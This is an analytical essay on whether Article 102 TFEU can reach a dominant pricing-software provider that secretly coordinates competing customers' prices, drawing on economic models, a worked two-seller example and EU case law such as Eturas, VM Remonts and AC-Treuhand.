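# Whether Article 102 TFEU can reach a dominant pricing-algorithm provider that coordinates its customers' prices

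## How one software provider can raise prices across a market without an agreement

Pricing software calculates what a firm should charge for its products. Some firms write their own, but many license it from a specialist supplier, and competitors often use the same one. That supplier can then calculate several rivals' prices together, as a single owner of all of them would. It can do this without the rivals asking for it or knowing about it.

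European Union competition law rests mainly on two prohibitions in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 prohibits firms from making agreements that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position in a market. If rival firms have not made an agreement, Article 101 may not apply, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 102 can apply instead, and against whom.

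Competition lawyers describe the arrangement as a hub and its spokes. The hub is the software provider, and the spokes are its customers, the competing sellers that use the software. In an ordinary hub-and-spoke cartel, the customers knowingly take part, whereas in unilateral coordination the provider sets or recommends their prices jointly without their agreement or knowledge.

### What the software does

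*Pricing algorithms* (2018), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines a pricing algorithm as any procedure that takes prices as an input or produces a price as its output. Other inputs can include the firm's costs, its past prices and profits, its competitors' stock levels, a shopper's browsing history and the weather. Some algorithms are simple rules, such as "match the lowest competing price", which Amazon offers to the sellers on its marketplace. Others use machine learning to try out prices, record what happens to profit and adjust. The CMA spoke to two suppliers, one that sold off-the-shelf software to Amazon sellers and one that took over its clients' marketplace pricing altogether.

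*A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A seller signs a contract with the provider, pays a fee and hands over its pricing data. The provider trains an algorithm on data from all its customers and any other data it has collected, then feeds in current data and sends each customer a recommended price. The customer decides whether to use it. Sellers have legitimate reasons to buy this service. A provider with many clients sees more data than any one of them, can afford a staff of data scientists, and can spread the cost of a better algorithm over all of them.

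One provider's pricing software can spread through a market quickly. The Danish company a2i Systems began offering its software to German petrol stations in 2017. *The risks of using algorithms in business*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that around 30% of German stations had adopted automated pricing software by mid-2018, and that most of the growth in adoption coincided with a2i's arrival.

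Two rivals that each run their own pricing software still set their prices separately. Each program is designed to increase one firm's profit and treats the other firm's price as a given, like the cost of stock. Prices can settle above the competitive level if each program comes to account for the other's reactions, an outcome economists call tacit coordination, but this is not guaranteed. A shared provider can coordinate prices without this mutual adjustment, because it calculates both prices and can choose them for their combined effect.

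A software provider may hold confidential data from competing sellers. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, modelled software that may take account of a demand shock at one seller when it sets prices for another. In the model, this sharing made the sellers' prices move more closely together, and the effect was stronger when one provider designed the algorithms than when the sellers designed their own.

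Not every shared provider coordinates its customers' prices; that depends on what its software maximizes. A provider can run each customer's pricing separately, with that customer's profit as the only target, and many may do so.

### Two sellers and one program

A small example shows how much that choice matters. Two customers of the same provider sell competing products. Each sells q = 100 − 2p + r units in a pricing period, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each unit costs 10 to supply. For every 1 a seller adds to its price, it loses two units of sales, one of which goes to its rival.

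A seller that prices for itself chooses its price p to maximize its profit, (p − 10)(100 − 2p + r), where r is the rival's price. Its best price is p = 30 + r/4. When both sellers price this way, each charges 40, sells 60 units at a margin of 30, and earns 1,800.

Suppose one seller raises its price from 40 to 41. Its profit falls by 2, to 1,798, while its rival sells one more unit and gains 30. A seller pricing alone has no reason to consider its rival's gain, but a provider that prices for both can. If both charge the same price p, each sells 100 − p units, and each seller's profit, (p − 10)(100 − p), is highest at a price of 55. Each then sells 45 units at a margin of 45 and earns 2,025. Consumers pay 37.5% more per unit and buy 90 units in total, down from 120.

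As in an ordinary cartel, each customer can gain by undercutting the joint price. If one customer overrides the software while its rival stays at 55, its best price is 30 + 55/4, or 43.75. It then sells 67.5 units and earns about 2,278, while the rival's earnings drop to about 1,519.

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete | 40 | 60 | 1,800 |
| The provider prices both jointly | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |
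| One customer overrides the software | 43.75 | 67.5 | about 2,278 |
| Its rival, still at 55 | 55 | 33.75 | about 1,519 |

If the rival then responded by also setting the price that was best for itself, it would charge about 40.94, the first seller would reply with about 40.23, and both prices would soon be back near 40. Joint pricing raises both customers' profits only as long as neither sets its price in its own interest alone.

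### Automatic prices and recommended prices

The CMA treated the temptation to undercut as the main caveat to its concerns about common software. Firms that use the same algorithm can still switch it off or modify it to charge less than their rivals, and it is not obvious that the software alone gives them a reason not to.

Automatic implementation largely removes the problem. If the provider's price goes straight onto the website or the petrol pump, no manager looks at 55 and considers charging 43.75 instead. The customer sees its profit rise from 1,800 to 2,025 after installing the software, as the provider promised, and has no particular reason to ask where the extra money came from.

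How often prices change matters more when the software only recommends them. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, point out that landlords probably do not change rents daily or even weekly, so they have time to consider and reject a recommendation. Petrol prices often change several times a day, so a station may have to let the software set its prices.

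A provider that only recommends prices can still get customers to follow its recommendations. It routinely receives their price data, so it can see who departs from the recommendations and cut them off. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the threat of losing the software is enough to secure compliance. If customers put enough weight on future profits, the provider can use almost the same algorithm as it would if it set the prices itself.

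The example supports this, assuming that expelling a customer returns the market to 40. A customer that overrides the software gains about 253 in one period, then loses 225 in every later period, not counting any saving on the fee. After two periods of exclusion, its losses exceed the gain.

A provider that wants to hide the purpose of its prices from sellers risks revealing something about it by threatening to withdraw the service if they don't follow those prices. The provider doesn't need this threat when its software implements prices automatically, so automatic implementation is the purest case of unilateral coordination.

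### What the provider stands to gain

The provider does not sell the products whose prices rise, so it has to profit through what it charges for the software. Software that raises a customer's profit from 1,800 to 2,025 per period is worth up to 225 more per period to that customer than software that does not, and the provider can try to collect part of the difference from each customer. The German Monopolies Commission, an expert body that advises the federal government, wrote in 2018 that a provider might see a contribution to collusion as an advantage because it makes the algorithm more attractive to users interested in profit, a passage that Harrington and Ortner quote.

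A commission on sales also gives the provider a reason to raise prices, though a weaker one. In the example, each customer's revenue is 2,400 when the two compete at a price of 40 and 2,475 at the joint price of 55. A provider that takes a percentage of revenue would do best at a price of 50, where each customer's revenue is 2,500. That price is lower than the 55 that maximizes the customers' profits, but well above the competitive price.

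Harrington and Ortner give a serious reason to doubt that the provider has an incentive to raise prices across the market. In their model, a provider designs an algorithm, sells access for a fixed fee and tries to earn as much as it can from fees alone, with no collusive agreement. Its software can distinguish strong demand from weak demand in different parts of the market, which the sellers cannot do. The provider could build in a markup above the competitive level and get its customers to apply it, but it chooses not to. The average price is the same as if the sellers had independently designed algorithms that used equally good information.

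The table shows that a high joint price helps subscribers, but it helps a seller that stays outside even more, because the outsider can undercut it. If the rival will charge 55 whatever happens, a seller earns 2,025 with the software and 2,278 without it. The provider would have to pay that seller about 253 to take the joint price, or offer other benefits worth at least as much. Better demand forecasts might be worth that. But every increase in the outsider's profit reduces the fee the provider can charge, so the provider earns more by leaving the markup out.

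How far this result carries over to unilateral coordination depends partly on the number of sellers. The model assumes so many that no single refusal affects anyone else's price. With only two, a refusal may well end the joint price, since the provider would have just one customer left to price for. The refusing seller's profit would then fall back to 1,800 instead of rising to 2,278, and the provider could again charge for the extra 225 that the joint price brings.

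The second feature is that sellers in the model know the algorithm before they decide whether to pay for it. Harrington and Ortner call this assumption stylized and defend it as a stand-in for what sellers learn over time. In unilateral coordination, customers by definition do not know about the joint pricing. They compare their profits with the software to their profits before it, which makes the software look better than it is. A customer that dropped the software for a few months and earned more would have reason to suspect joint pricing, so customers might not stay ignorant, but their ignorance could last long enough for the joint pricing to do harm.

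The economist behind much of this work has not settled on one answer either. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, holds that a provider "may even have an incentive" to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or knowledge. The model with Ortner, dated December 2025, finds no such markup. (Harrington discloses there that a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company had retained him, and states that no party to it funded the study.)

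The provider can cause harm even without a markup. In the model with Ortner, the provider makes prices vary more than competing sellers would, with higher prices when demand is strong and lower prices when it is weak. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, an earlier paper in the same line of research, reaches the same result and finds that this variation reduces consumer welfare and raises industry profit, with larger effects when the products are close substitutes. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington 2020) finds harm even when only one firm in the market adopts the software, and the harm grows as more firms adopt it.

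On balance, a software provider has an incentive to raise its customers' prices jointly, and that incentive is strongest where sellers are few, where the provider takes a share of revenue, or where customers cannot easily tell what they would earn without the software. A provider with hundreds of well-informed customers on flat fees has much less to gain from a joint markup.

### What Articles 101 and 102 prohibit

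Article 101 covers agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, and it is the unit that EU law holds liable. The article applies if the conduct is capable of affecting trade between Member States and has the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition. Price fixing is the treaty's first example. A restrictive agreement can escape the prohibition if it brings efficiencies, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

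An agreement requires at least two parties, and so does a concerted practice. The EU's Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The word "knowingly" is important because a firm may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, and charging the same price as a rival does not by itself infringe Article 101.

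The two customers at 55 have never been in contact, and neither has promised the other anything. Each has a contract with the provider, and that contract is an agreement between undertakings. But each customer agreed only to a licence for software that would help it set its own prices, not to a scheme that also covers its rival's prices.

An undertaking can infringe Article 102 without anyone else's consent. The article prohibits "any abuse by one or more undertakings of a dominant position" in the internal market or a substantial part of it, where the abuse may affect trade between Member States. A dominant position is economic strength that lets an undertaking act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Holding such a position is lawful in itself. The treaty's first example of abuse is directly or indirectly imposing unfair prices or other unfair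 trading conditions.

If a pricing-algorithm provider is dominant anywhere, it is probably in the supply of pricing software, but consumers overpay in other markets, such as petrol or hotel rooms. The firms that charge those prices may each be too small to be dominant. This makes Article 102 difficult to apply, even though it covers conduct by a single firm and its word "indirectly" might seem to include raising prices through other firms.

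### How the question arose

The idea that a common algorithm could serve as a hub goes back to 2015, when the competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke included it in a set of scenarios for collusion by software. In its 2018 paper, the CMA ranked the hub scenario as the most immediate risk because it required only that competitors adopt the same pricing model, while the others required pricing software to become more advanced and more widespread. The CMA also thought that a provider might become a hub without intending to.

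It was more worried about sellers that delegate their pricing decisions to a common intermediary than about sellers that just happen to use the same program. It proposed judging how serious a case was by how much of the market had delegated its pricing, whether the provider used non-public data from several competitors, and whether the algorithm aimed to maximise the customers' joint profit. If a large enough share of an industry used a single algorithm, the resulting structure could have "the ability and incentive to increase prices".

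The CMA's concern was about a pricing algorithm used by "a sufficiently large proportion of an industry". Later writers often describe the provider as dominant, a word that comes from Oxera's 2020 summary of the CMA's position. But a provider could serve most of a market without being dominant in the legal sense, if its customers could quickly switch to rivals. The CMA also did not propose Article 102 as the remedy. It thought that existing analysis of hub-and-spoke arrangements could be sufficient "if certain criteria can be established". Because its paper was a work of economics, it did not consider whether any particular use of pricing software was lawful.

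Three years later, Dorner (2021) asked in *Algorithmic collusion* what happens if those criteria cannot be established. Dorner, who was then at ETH Zurich and had a background in machine learning, found little evidence that self-learning algorithms could collude in real markets, and advised against changing the law because of them. But he thought the problem of shared providers might already justify legislation.

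He argues that customers are likely to be unaware that their provider coordinates prices, unless they chose it for that reason, because they gain very little from knowing. The example supports this, since a customer earns 2,025 whether or not it knows about the joint price. Knowing would only show the customer that undercutting is profitable, and expose it to liability if it went along with the joint price.

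But if the customers are unaware of the coordination, Dorner argues, there is no agreement between them and the provider. No one is then liable under Article 101, even though the provider knew about the coordination. He thinks a provider is unlikely to coordinate prices by accident. Even a provider that tells a self-learning program to maximize joint profit should expect the program to coordinate prices.

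He accepts that customers might still be liable if they could reasonably have foreseen the coordination, and once a scheme has come to light they presumably could foresee its continuation. But he sees a clear gap compared with older hub-and-spoke cartels, because software that simply sets the price sends no message. In those cartels, a single explicit message from the hub could be enough to implicate firms that never replied. The leading case on such messages is *Eturas*, a Court of Justice judgment about a Lithuanian travel-booking system.

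Dorner then discusses Article 102 in a single sentence. Someone could invoke it, he writes, citing earlier work by Axel Gautier, Ashwin Ittoo and Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel, but it is "not clear what the barriers for this might be", or who would be liable. He leaves both questions open and proposes new rules. He also sees a similar gap in the United States, where the best-known litigation over shared pricing software has since concerned RealPage, which recommends apartment rents to competing landlords.

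## The case for relying on Article 101, and where it stops

Lawyers who advise companies on pricing software often treat it as a matter for Article 101 alone. Under Article 101, an authority does not have to prove that anyone is dominant. If competitors agree on prices through an algorithm, the European Commission typically treats that as a cartel, whatever the market conditions. A concerted practice needs no contract, meeting or promise, so the concept might cover rivals who merely use the same software.

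*Algorithmic Pricing Emerges as Enforcement Priority for EU & UK Antitrust Regulators* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that European enforcers will consider the existing rules broad enough to cover algorithmic pricing. In the firm's view, a software vendor can link competitors indirectly. A seller can break the law by entering confidential data into a shared application if the seller knows, or reasonably ought to know, that rivals may rely on the data. The vendor can also be liable if it knowingly enables coordination. However, the firm adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the traditional tools can deal with what is new about algorithms.

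In *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, Wiggers (2026) takes the firmer view that a company cannot escape liability by pointing to its software supplier or to its own lack of understanding of how the system works. He expects companies to find out what data a pricing tool uses, how it turns that data into prices, and whether their competitors use something similar.

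The argument is strongest when a customer lets the software set its prices automatically. Article 101 requires each firm to decide its own conduct on the market, and this customer has knowingly handed that decision to a provider that also works for its rivals, even though it may not know the formula. The Court of Justice has more than once rejected the defence that a firm never replied to a proposal or never traded in the market where prices rose. Perhaps it would also reject the defence that a firm did not know how its prices were calculated.

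### When silence counts as consent

*Eturas* is the judgment closest to shared pricing software. The Lithuanian company Eturas licensed an online booking system to travel agencies, which used it to sell package holidays on their own websites. According to the judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces, the company's director emailed at least one agency on 25 August 2009, under the heading "Vote", to ask whether online discounts should be cut from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator told at least two agencies through the system's internal mailbox that from 2 pm the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3%. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

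In 2012 the Lithuanian Competition Council found that 30 agencies and Eturas had infringed Article 101. It fined all of them except the agency that had reported the practice. In the Council's view, an agency that did not object could assume that the others would apply the same cap, so its silence amounted to consent. Some agencies answered that they had never read the message, and others had not sold any holidays through the system.

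Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether sending the message was enough to show that the agencies knew, or ought to have known, about the cap. The Court held in 2016 that the presumption of innocence prevents a court from inferring this from the sending of the message alone. A court may presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports that inference, but the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it never opened that part of its mailbox.

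The Court was much stricter with agencies that knew of the message. A court may presume that they took part in a concerted practice, even if they never answered the message or contacted each other. They can rebut the presumption by publicly distancing themselves, reporting the practice, or providing other evidence, such as evidence that they systematically gave discounts above the cap. Because an agency could not know who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could be enough to rebut the presumption.

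Supporters of Article 101 can fairly call this test flexible. But the Court also held that if the authority cannot prove an agency knew of the message, the cap in the software is not enough to show that the agency took part. The authority needs other objective and consistent evidence that the agency tacitly assented. Wiggers overlooks this limit when he summarizes the case by saying that sending the message and applying the cap "sufficed" to presume collusion.

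If a provider coordinates prices without telling its customers, the authority has evidence of the technical change but no message to the customers about it. A concerted practice requires that firms concert with each other, that they then act on the market, and that the concertation causes their conduct. In the two-seller example, both customers charge 55 because of the joint pricing, but they have not concerted with each other.

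The travel agencies also had clearer signs of coordination than users of pricing software would. The cap was the same round number for every agency, eight agencies advertised the 3% discount on their websites, and it appeared in a window during booking. A price of 55 from pricing software would look like any other price. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) reports that the Lithuanian court applied the ruling to the individual agencies later in 2016.

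### When a customer answers for its provider

If the customer knew nothing, an authority might still try to treat the provider's acts as the customer's own. A company is normally liable for what its employees do on its behalf, even if its managers are unaware. In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, the Court of Justice decided how far this liability extends to the acts of outside contractors.

Pinsent Masons reports that three companies bidding for the same public contract in Latvia shared a legal adviser without knowing it. An employee of the adviser used the prices in one tender to draw up the other two, and Latvia's competition authority fined all three companies for a concerted practice. If software had done what the employee did, the facts would be close to unilateral coordination.

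The Court held that a provider which sells its services independently is a separate undertaking, and that its acts "cannot automatically be attributed" to its clients. A client can be liable for a concerted practice because of such a provider's acts only if it meets one of three conditions, which Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, quotes in full:

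- Control: the provider was in fact acting under the client's direction or control.
- Awareness: the client knew of the anticompetitive objectives of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them.
- Foreseeability: the client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts of its competitors and the provider, and was prepared to accept the risk.

The Court did not adopt the stricter rule that Advocate General Wathelet had proposed in his opinion on the case. Under his rule, the client would have been liable unless it produced convincing evidence in its defence, including evidence of the precautions it took when choosing the provider and supervising the work. This would have greatly strengthened the case for relying on Article 101, because every user of shared pricing software would have had to show that it had checked what the software did.

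A customer's ability to switch off the software does not satisfy the control condition, because the customer can reject a price but doesn't decide how the provider calculates it. A provider that serves many rivals and chooses what its program maximizes is acting independently of each of them. The condition could still cover custom software that the provider runs on one seller's instructions.

Most of the disagreement is about foreseeability. Sanchez-Graells argues that the foreseeability condition can never apply to a client of an independent provider. The Court took it from *Anic*, an earlier case about a firm that had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the other members were likely to do. A client that attended no meetings has no comparable basis for judging this. If it knows about the collusion, the awareness condition already covers it, and if it doesn't, he thinks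 any finding that it should have foreseen the collusion would be speculation.

That goes too far for pricing software. A customer may have read a brochure that promises higher prices across the whole market, or signed a contract that lets the provider use the customer's confidential data to set prices for others. Either would be some evidence that the customer knew of joint pricing, though not proof.

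The condition's wording raises another difficulty, because the client must have been able to foresee the anticompetitive acts "of its competitors and the service provider". In unilateral coordination the competitors have committed no such acts; like the client, they have only installed software. Each customer's liability would then depend on the other's, which is circular. A court could avoid this by holding that customers who each foresaw and accepted joint pricing had concerted with one another through the provider. That would be a plausible extension of *VM Remonts*, but the Court did not decide the point there.

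### When a provider answers for a cartel

The provider is the obvious target under Article 101 because it knows that it is coordinating its customers' prices. It does not sell the petrol or hotel rooms being priced, but the Court of Justice has held that this is no defence.

In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the liability of a Zurich consultancy that had worked for two cartels of chemical producers. In return for payment, AC-Treuhand organized and attended the producers' meetings, collected and supplied sales data, offered to mediate when tensions arose, and encouraged the producers to compromise. It argued that Article 101 applies only to firms with some connection to the market in which competition suffers. Advocate General Wahl largely agreed. As Steptoe's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* explains, he thought that a mere facilitator could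 not be liable if it was not active on the affected or related markets and the agreement did not restrict its own business.

The Court disagreed, finding nothing in the wording of Article 101 that limits it to firms active on the affected market. The article covers arrangements between firms at different levels of trade as well as between competitors, and an arrangement needs to affect the commercial conduct of only one party. The Court reasoned that any other reading would make it impossible to stop a firm from actively contributing to a restriction of competition if that firm did business on a different market.

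National authorities have applied the same idea to software companies. Lithuania fined Eturas, although it was not active on the market in question. In *Proptech* (2021), Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, fined several estate agents and the software companies that served them. The agents shared their property listings through a common system and had agreed on minimum fees. According to Ashurst's *Spanish competition authority finds real estate brokers and software providers*, the software companies "actively and consciously" helped to enforce the agreement. Clifford Chance (2022) adds that their systems allowed listings to be limited to agents who had signed up to the agreement. The CNMC rejected the companies' defence that they had only followed their clients' instructions.

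*Proptech* settles that a software supplier can be liable in Europe for its part in a price-fixing scheme. It does not help much with unilateral coordination, because the estate agents had made an agreement that the software companies could help to enforce. The CNMC also acknowledged that no one had used complex algorithms or artificial intelligence to fix prices dynamically.

AC-Treuhand, too, was helping a cartel. To hold a firm liable for a whole infringement of this kind, the Commission must show that the firm intended to contribute to the "common objectives pursued by all the participants", and that it knew what the other participants were planning or doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. If the customers know nothing, they have no common objective or plan, even though the provider clearly intends to coordinate their prices. So a provider that helps willing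 rivals agree on 55 infringes Article 101, but it may not if it brings them to 55 without their knowledge.

A supporter of Article 101 can point instead to the software licence between the provider and each customer. In its statement *Antitrust* (2015), the European Commission welcomed the judgment and read it as confirming that AC-Treuhand's service agreement was itself illegal. Perhaps a pricing licence can be illegal in the same way. If the software sets prices automatically, the licence lets the provider decide what the customer charges. Eturas's licences, however, contained no term that allowed the administrator to change an agency's prices.

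This is probably the best argument for reaching a provider whose customers do not know that it coordinates their prices, but the Court's reasoning makes it hard to sustain. The Court emphasized that the very purpose of AC-Treuhand's contracts was to achieve the cartels' aims "in full knowledge of the facts". The parties to an agreement must also want the same thing, and the customer wanted only prices for itself. Article 101 covers agreements that restrict competition only in their effect, so a court could disregard the customer's intent. But it would then have to treat the joint pricing as part of the customer's agreement with the provider, even though the customer did not know about it.

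Article 101 could apply, however, if even one customer finds out about the coordination. Suppose one of the two sellers learns that the provider is also holding its rival's price at 55, and keeps using the software for that reason. That seller and the provider now knowingly share a plan, and *AC-Treuhand* suggests that it does not matter that only one of them sells the product. Both could be liable, while the unaware rival would not be. A provider with hundreds of customers may find it difficult to keep the coordination secret from all of them.

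### The Commission's guidelines on shared algorithms

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, do not bind the courts, but they are its fullest statement on how Article 101 applies to shared pricing tools. The Commission writes that an algorithm remains under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee or a consultant working under the firm's direction, and that the firm is liable even if an algorithm informed its actions. This passage is about firms "involved in illegal pricing practices", so although it seems to support the broad view directly, it only prevents a firm from using its algorithm as an excuse for an infringement. The infringement itself still has to be established.

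Most of the relevant guidance treats shared software as a channel for exchanging information. The Commission warns that combining competitors' confidential data in a pricing tool from a single IT company "could amount to horizontal collusion". It also considers that a seller probably infringes Article 101 by putting a pricing rule, such as one that sets prices 5% below a particular competitor's, into a shared tool, even if no one has explicitly agreed to align prices.

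Whether a firm is liable depends on its role and on what it knew. A seller that supplies confidential data infringes Article 101 if it intends the provider to share the data with competitors or agrees, even tacitly, that it may. The seller may also infringe if it could reasonably have foreseen the sharing and accepted the risk. The standard is higher for a competitor that receives the information, which must know of the anticompetitive aims and intend to contribute to them. Users of pricing software have both roles, because each supplies data and receives a price that may reflect the other users' data. The Commission states that a seller does not infringe if the provider passes on its data without telling the seller.

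An approach centred on confidential data can also miss joint pricing. A provider could use public prices to estimate how two petrol stations' sales depend on each other, then choose the two prices that maximize their combined profit. The Commission regards feeding public data into pricing software as legal. The harm here comes from maximizing combined profit, even if the customers have exchanged no information.

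Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), a law firm's analysis, points out that customers of a shared tool may lack the awareness the Commission requires, because they may not know that their competitors use the tool or that their own data helps to price a competitor's products. The firm observes that knowing less about the tool and its other users "might remain the best strategy" for reducing legal risk. It doubts that this is realistic, since how the tool works and who else uses it are likely to be selling points. Even so, the awareness requirement gives customers a reason to avoid finding out.

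### Customers who knew, suspected or had no idea

The outcome under these tests depends mostly on what the customers knew. The table assumes that all the provider's customers are in the same position and keep using the software.

| What the customers knew | *Eturas* | *VM Remonts* | The provider, under *AC-Treuhand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider told them about the joint pricing | A court may presume that they took part, unless they rebut this | They meet the awareness condition if they intended to contribute | Liable |
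| They suspected it | Liable only if other evidence shows knowledge or tacit assent | They may meet the foreseeability condition | Liable if the customers are |
| They had no idea | Not liable | Not liable, unless they controlled the provider | Probably not liable |

Customers who suspected joint pricing are the hardest to classify under Article 101. Suppose a petrol station knows that the station across the road uses the same provider, and both have become more profitable since they installed the software. Joint pricing could explain the higher profits, but so could better demand forecasts, which the provider advertised. An authority would have a stronger case if the station had asked whether the provider took its rival's profit into account, received an evasive answer and kept using the software. The case would be stronger still if a salesperson had promised that prices would rise across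 the whole town.

The broad view of Article 101 is therefore convincing for many real arrangements, because providers often have to explain why their product makes money, and their explanations can become evidence. The view fails for customers who had no warning of the coordination.

### What European authorities are investigating

Public enforcement in Europe has so far concentrated on collusion and information sharing between competitors. Wiggers lists the main cases as of 1 April 2026. A senior Commission official confirmed in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way in different sectors. In March 2026 another official confirmed that the Commission was pursuing such cases and reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for suspicious pricing. Wiggers names no company in these investigations.

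The UK's CMA, which applies a national rule similar to Article 101, announced a formal investigation on 2 March 2026 into the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott and CoStar's data company STR. It suspects that the hotels shared sensitive information through STR's analytics platform. The case involves a common provider, but not one suspected of secretly setting the hotels' prices.

Poland's competition authority had two investigations open. One concerned banks that may have coordinated interest rates and fees using algorithms and data from the country's largest credit-risk database. The other concerned three pharmaceutical wholesalers that together held about 80% of their market and may have exchanged prices, margins and sales volumes through shared IT systems.

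Two inquiries into airline pricing were not investigations of suspected infringements. Italy's authority reported in July 2025 that it had found no evidence of unlawful collusion on routes to Sicily and Sardinia, though it criticized fares for being hard to compare. The Dutch authority opened a market study the same month and had made no finding of unlawful conduct.

None of these cases, as Wiggers describes them, involves an allegation that a provider coordinated customers who knew nothing about it. That may be because the practice is rare. It may also be because authorities look for agreements and no customer would know enough to report the practice.

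### Whether exposure closes the gap

One argument is that the gap in Article 101 is only temporary, because customers who start out unaware of the joint pricing cannot stay unaware once an authority or a newspaper has exposed it. Dorner conceded that, after such exposure, customers can presumably foresee that the joint pricing will continue.

The argument is sound for a customer that keeps using the provider as before. The customer now knows that the provider prices for it and its rivals together, and it can guess that the rivals have seen the same news. That puts it in much the same position as a travel agency that read Eturas's message and stayed silent. An authority would still have to prove that the customer knew, because publishing an article doesn't prove that someone read it, just as sending a message doesn't. The authority could solve this by writing to every customer and asking for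 a reply.

But these customers would become liable only when they found out about the joint pricing. In the two-seller example, consumers pay 15 too much on each of 90 units, or 1,350 per period. If the joint pricing lasts for 24 periods before anyone discovers it, consumers will have overpaid by 32,400, and there may be no one liable for any of it under Article 101.

Discovery may also take a long time. *Eturas* began when one agency reported the practice to the authority, which granted it immunity from fines. Secret cartels often end this way, because every member knows enough to report the others. Customers who don't know that their prices are coordinated have nothing to report, so the practice that is hardest to reach under Article 101 is also the least likely to be discovered.

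The CMA warned about common pricing software in 2018 and the Commission did so in 2023, but these general warnings probably don't make joint pricing foreseeable to every business that uses the software. They apply equally to customers whose provider prices each of them separately, and a customer can't work out from them which kind of provider it has. The Court of Justice held in *AC-Treuhand* that professionals must take special care to assess the risks of what they do. But the question there was whether the consultancy could have foreseen how the courts would interpret the law, whereas a customer of a pricing provider would have to foresee a fact that the provider is hiding.

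The coordination may remain unilateral even after it is exposed. The provider might promise to stop, and a customer that reasonably believes the promise has not accepted the risk that it will be broken. Or the provider might carry on openly while its customers object. Under *Eturas*, a travel agency can rebut the presumption that it took part by clearly objecting to the system's administrator. Some of the agencies said that they had kept using Eturas's system because there was no other and building their own would have cost too much. If every customer objects and none can afford to leave, the provider is still acting alone, and the customers' inability to leave is also evidence that it is dominant.

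## The case that the provider abuses its own dominant position

Article 102 does not require an agreement, so a dominant provider cannot defend itself by showing that its customers were unaware of the coordination. Suppose one provider is dominant in the supply of pricing software to petrol stations, and its software keeps two competing stations' prices at 55 when they would otherwise charge 40. An authority would still have to identify the abuse, because a dominant firm can lawfully make money in many ways.

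Competition lawyers distinguish exploitative abuses, which harm trading partners or consumers directly, from exclusionary abuses, which hinder competition by methods other than competition on the merits. Joint pricing looks like exploitation, since drivers pay more for petrol. But the European Commission has seldom pursued exploitative abuses alone, and its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) cover only exclusionary ones.

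### Why abuse rules suit a provider that acts alone

Dorner took the idea of using Article 102 from a 2020 article by Gautier, Ittoo and Van Cleynenbreugel on price discrimination and collusion by AI algorithms. Brunton, a law clerk at Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, argues for it at length in *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel* (2025). He compares the United States, the EU and Canada and concludes that abuse rules are more promising than cartel rules in all three. His main example is the US government's complaint accusing RealPage of both unlawful agreements and monopolization.

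His best point comes from the economist Benjamin Klein. To prove a hub-and-spoke cartel in the United States, the government needs evidence that the spokes agreed with one another. A hub with market power doesn't need such an agreement, because it can threaten to withdraw its service from each spoke separately. So the more powerful the hub is, the less likely the spokes are to have left evidence of an agreement. Klein was writing about American cases, but his reasoning also applies in Europe, where cartel rules work worst against powerful providers and abuse rules can reach only those providers.

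Under Article 102, an authority also does not have to prove what the provider intended. The European Commission describes abuse as an objective concept, though it accepts evidence of intent as relevant. A provider that set a self-learning program to maximize its customers' combined profit could not escape liability by saying it never meant to raise petrol prices.

Brunton concedes that this approach has a serious drawback. If the provider became dominant by attracting customers with the profits of coordination, the authority cannot act until the scheme has succeeded. A smaller provider could do the same in one town and remain outside Article 102.

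He is less helpful on what the abuse would be. He argues that the provider shuts out rival software companies by collecting data they cannot match, but the drivers complain about the price of petrol, which is a different harm with a different legal test.

### The pump price as an unfair price

Article 102(a) covers unfair prices and unfair trading conditions that a dominant firm imposes "directly or indirectly". The Court of Justice set the test for prices in *United Brands* (1978). An authority must first show that the price is excessive compared with the economic value of the product, and then that it is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products.

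Monti and de Streel's *Exploitative Abuses* (2023) traces how the Court has since made this test more precise. (The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported their research.) In *AKKA/LAA* (2017), which concerned copyright fees in Latvia, the Court held that a price must be appreciably above the benchmark, and stay there for some time, to be an abuse. An authority should also use more than one comparison to find the benchmark.

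This test is hard to meet. In *United Brands* the Commission found that prices in some countries were sometimes 100% higher than in Ireland, and the Court still annulled its finding of excessive pricing. The joint price of 55 is only 37.5% above the competitive price. But the authority would have a much better benchmark than usual, because it could rerun the provider's program on the same data, with each station's own profit as the only target, and compare the results.

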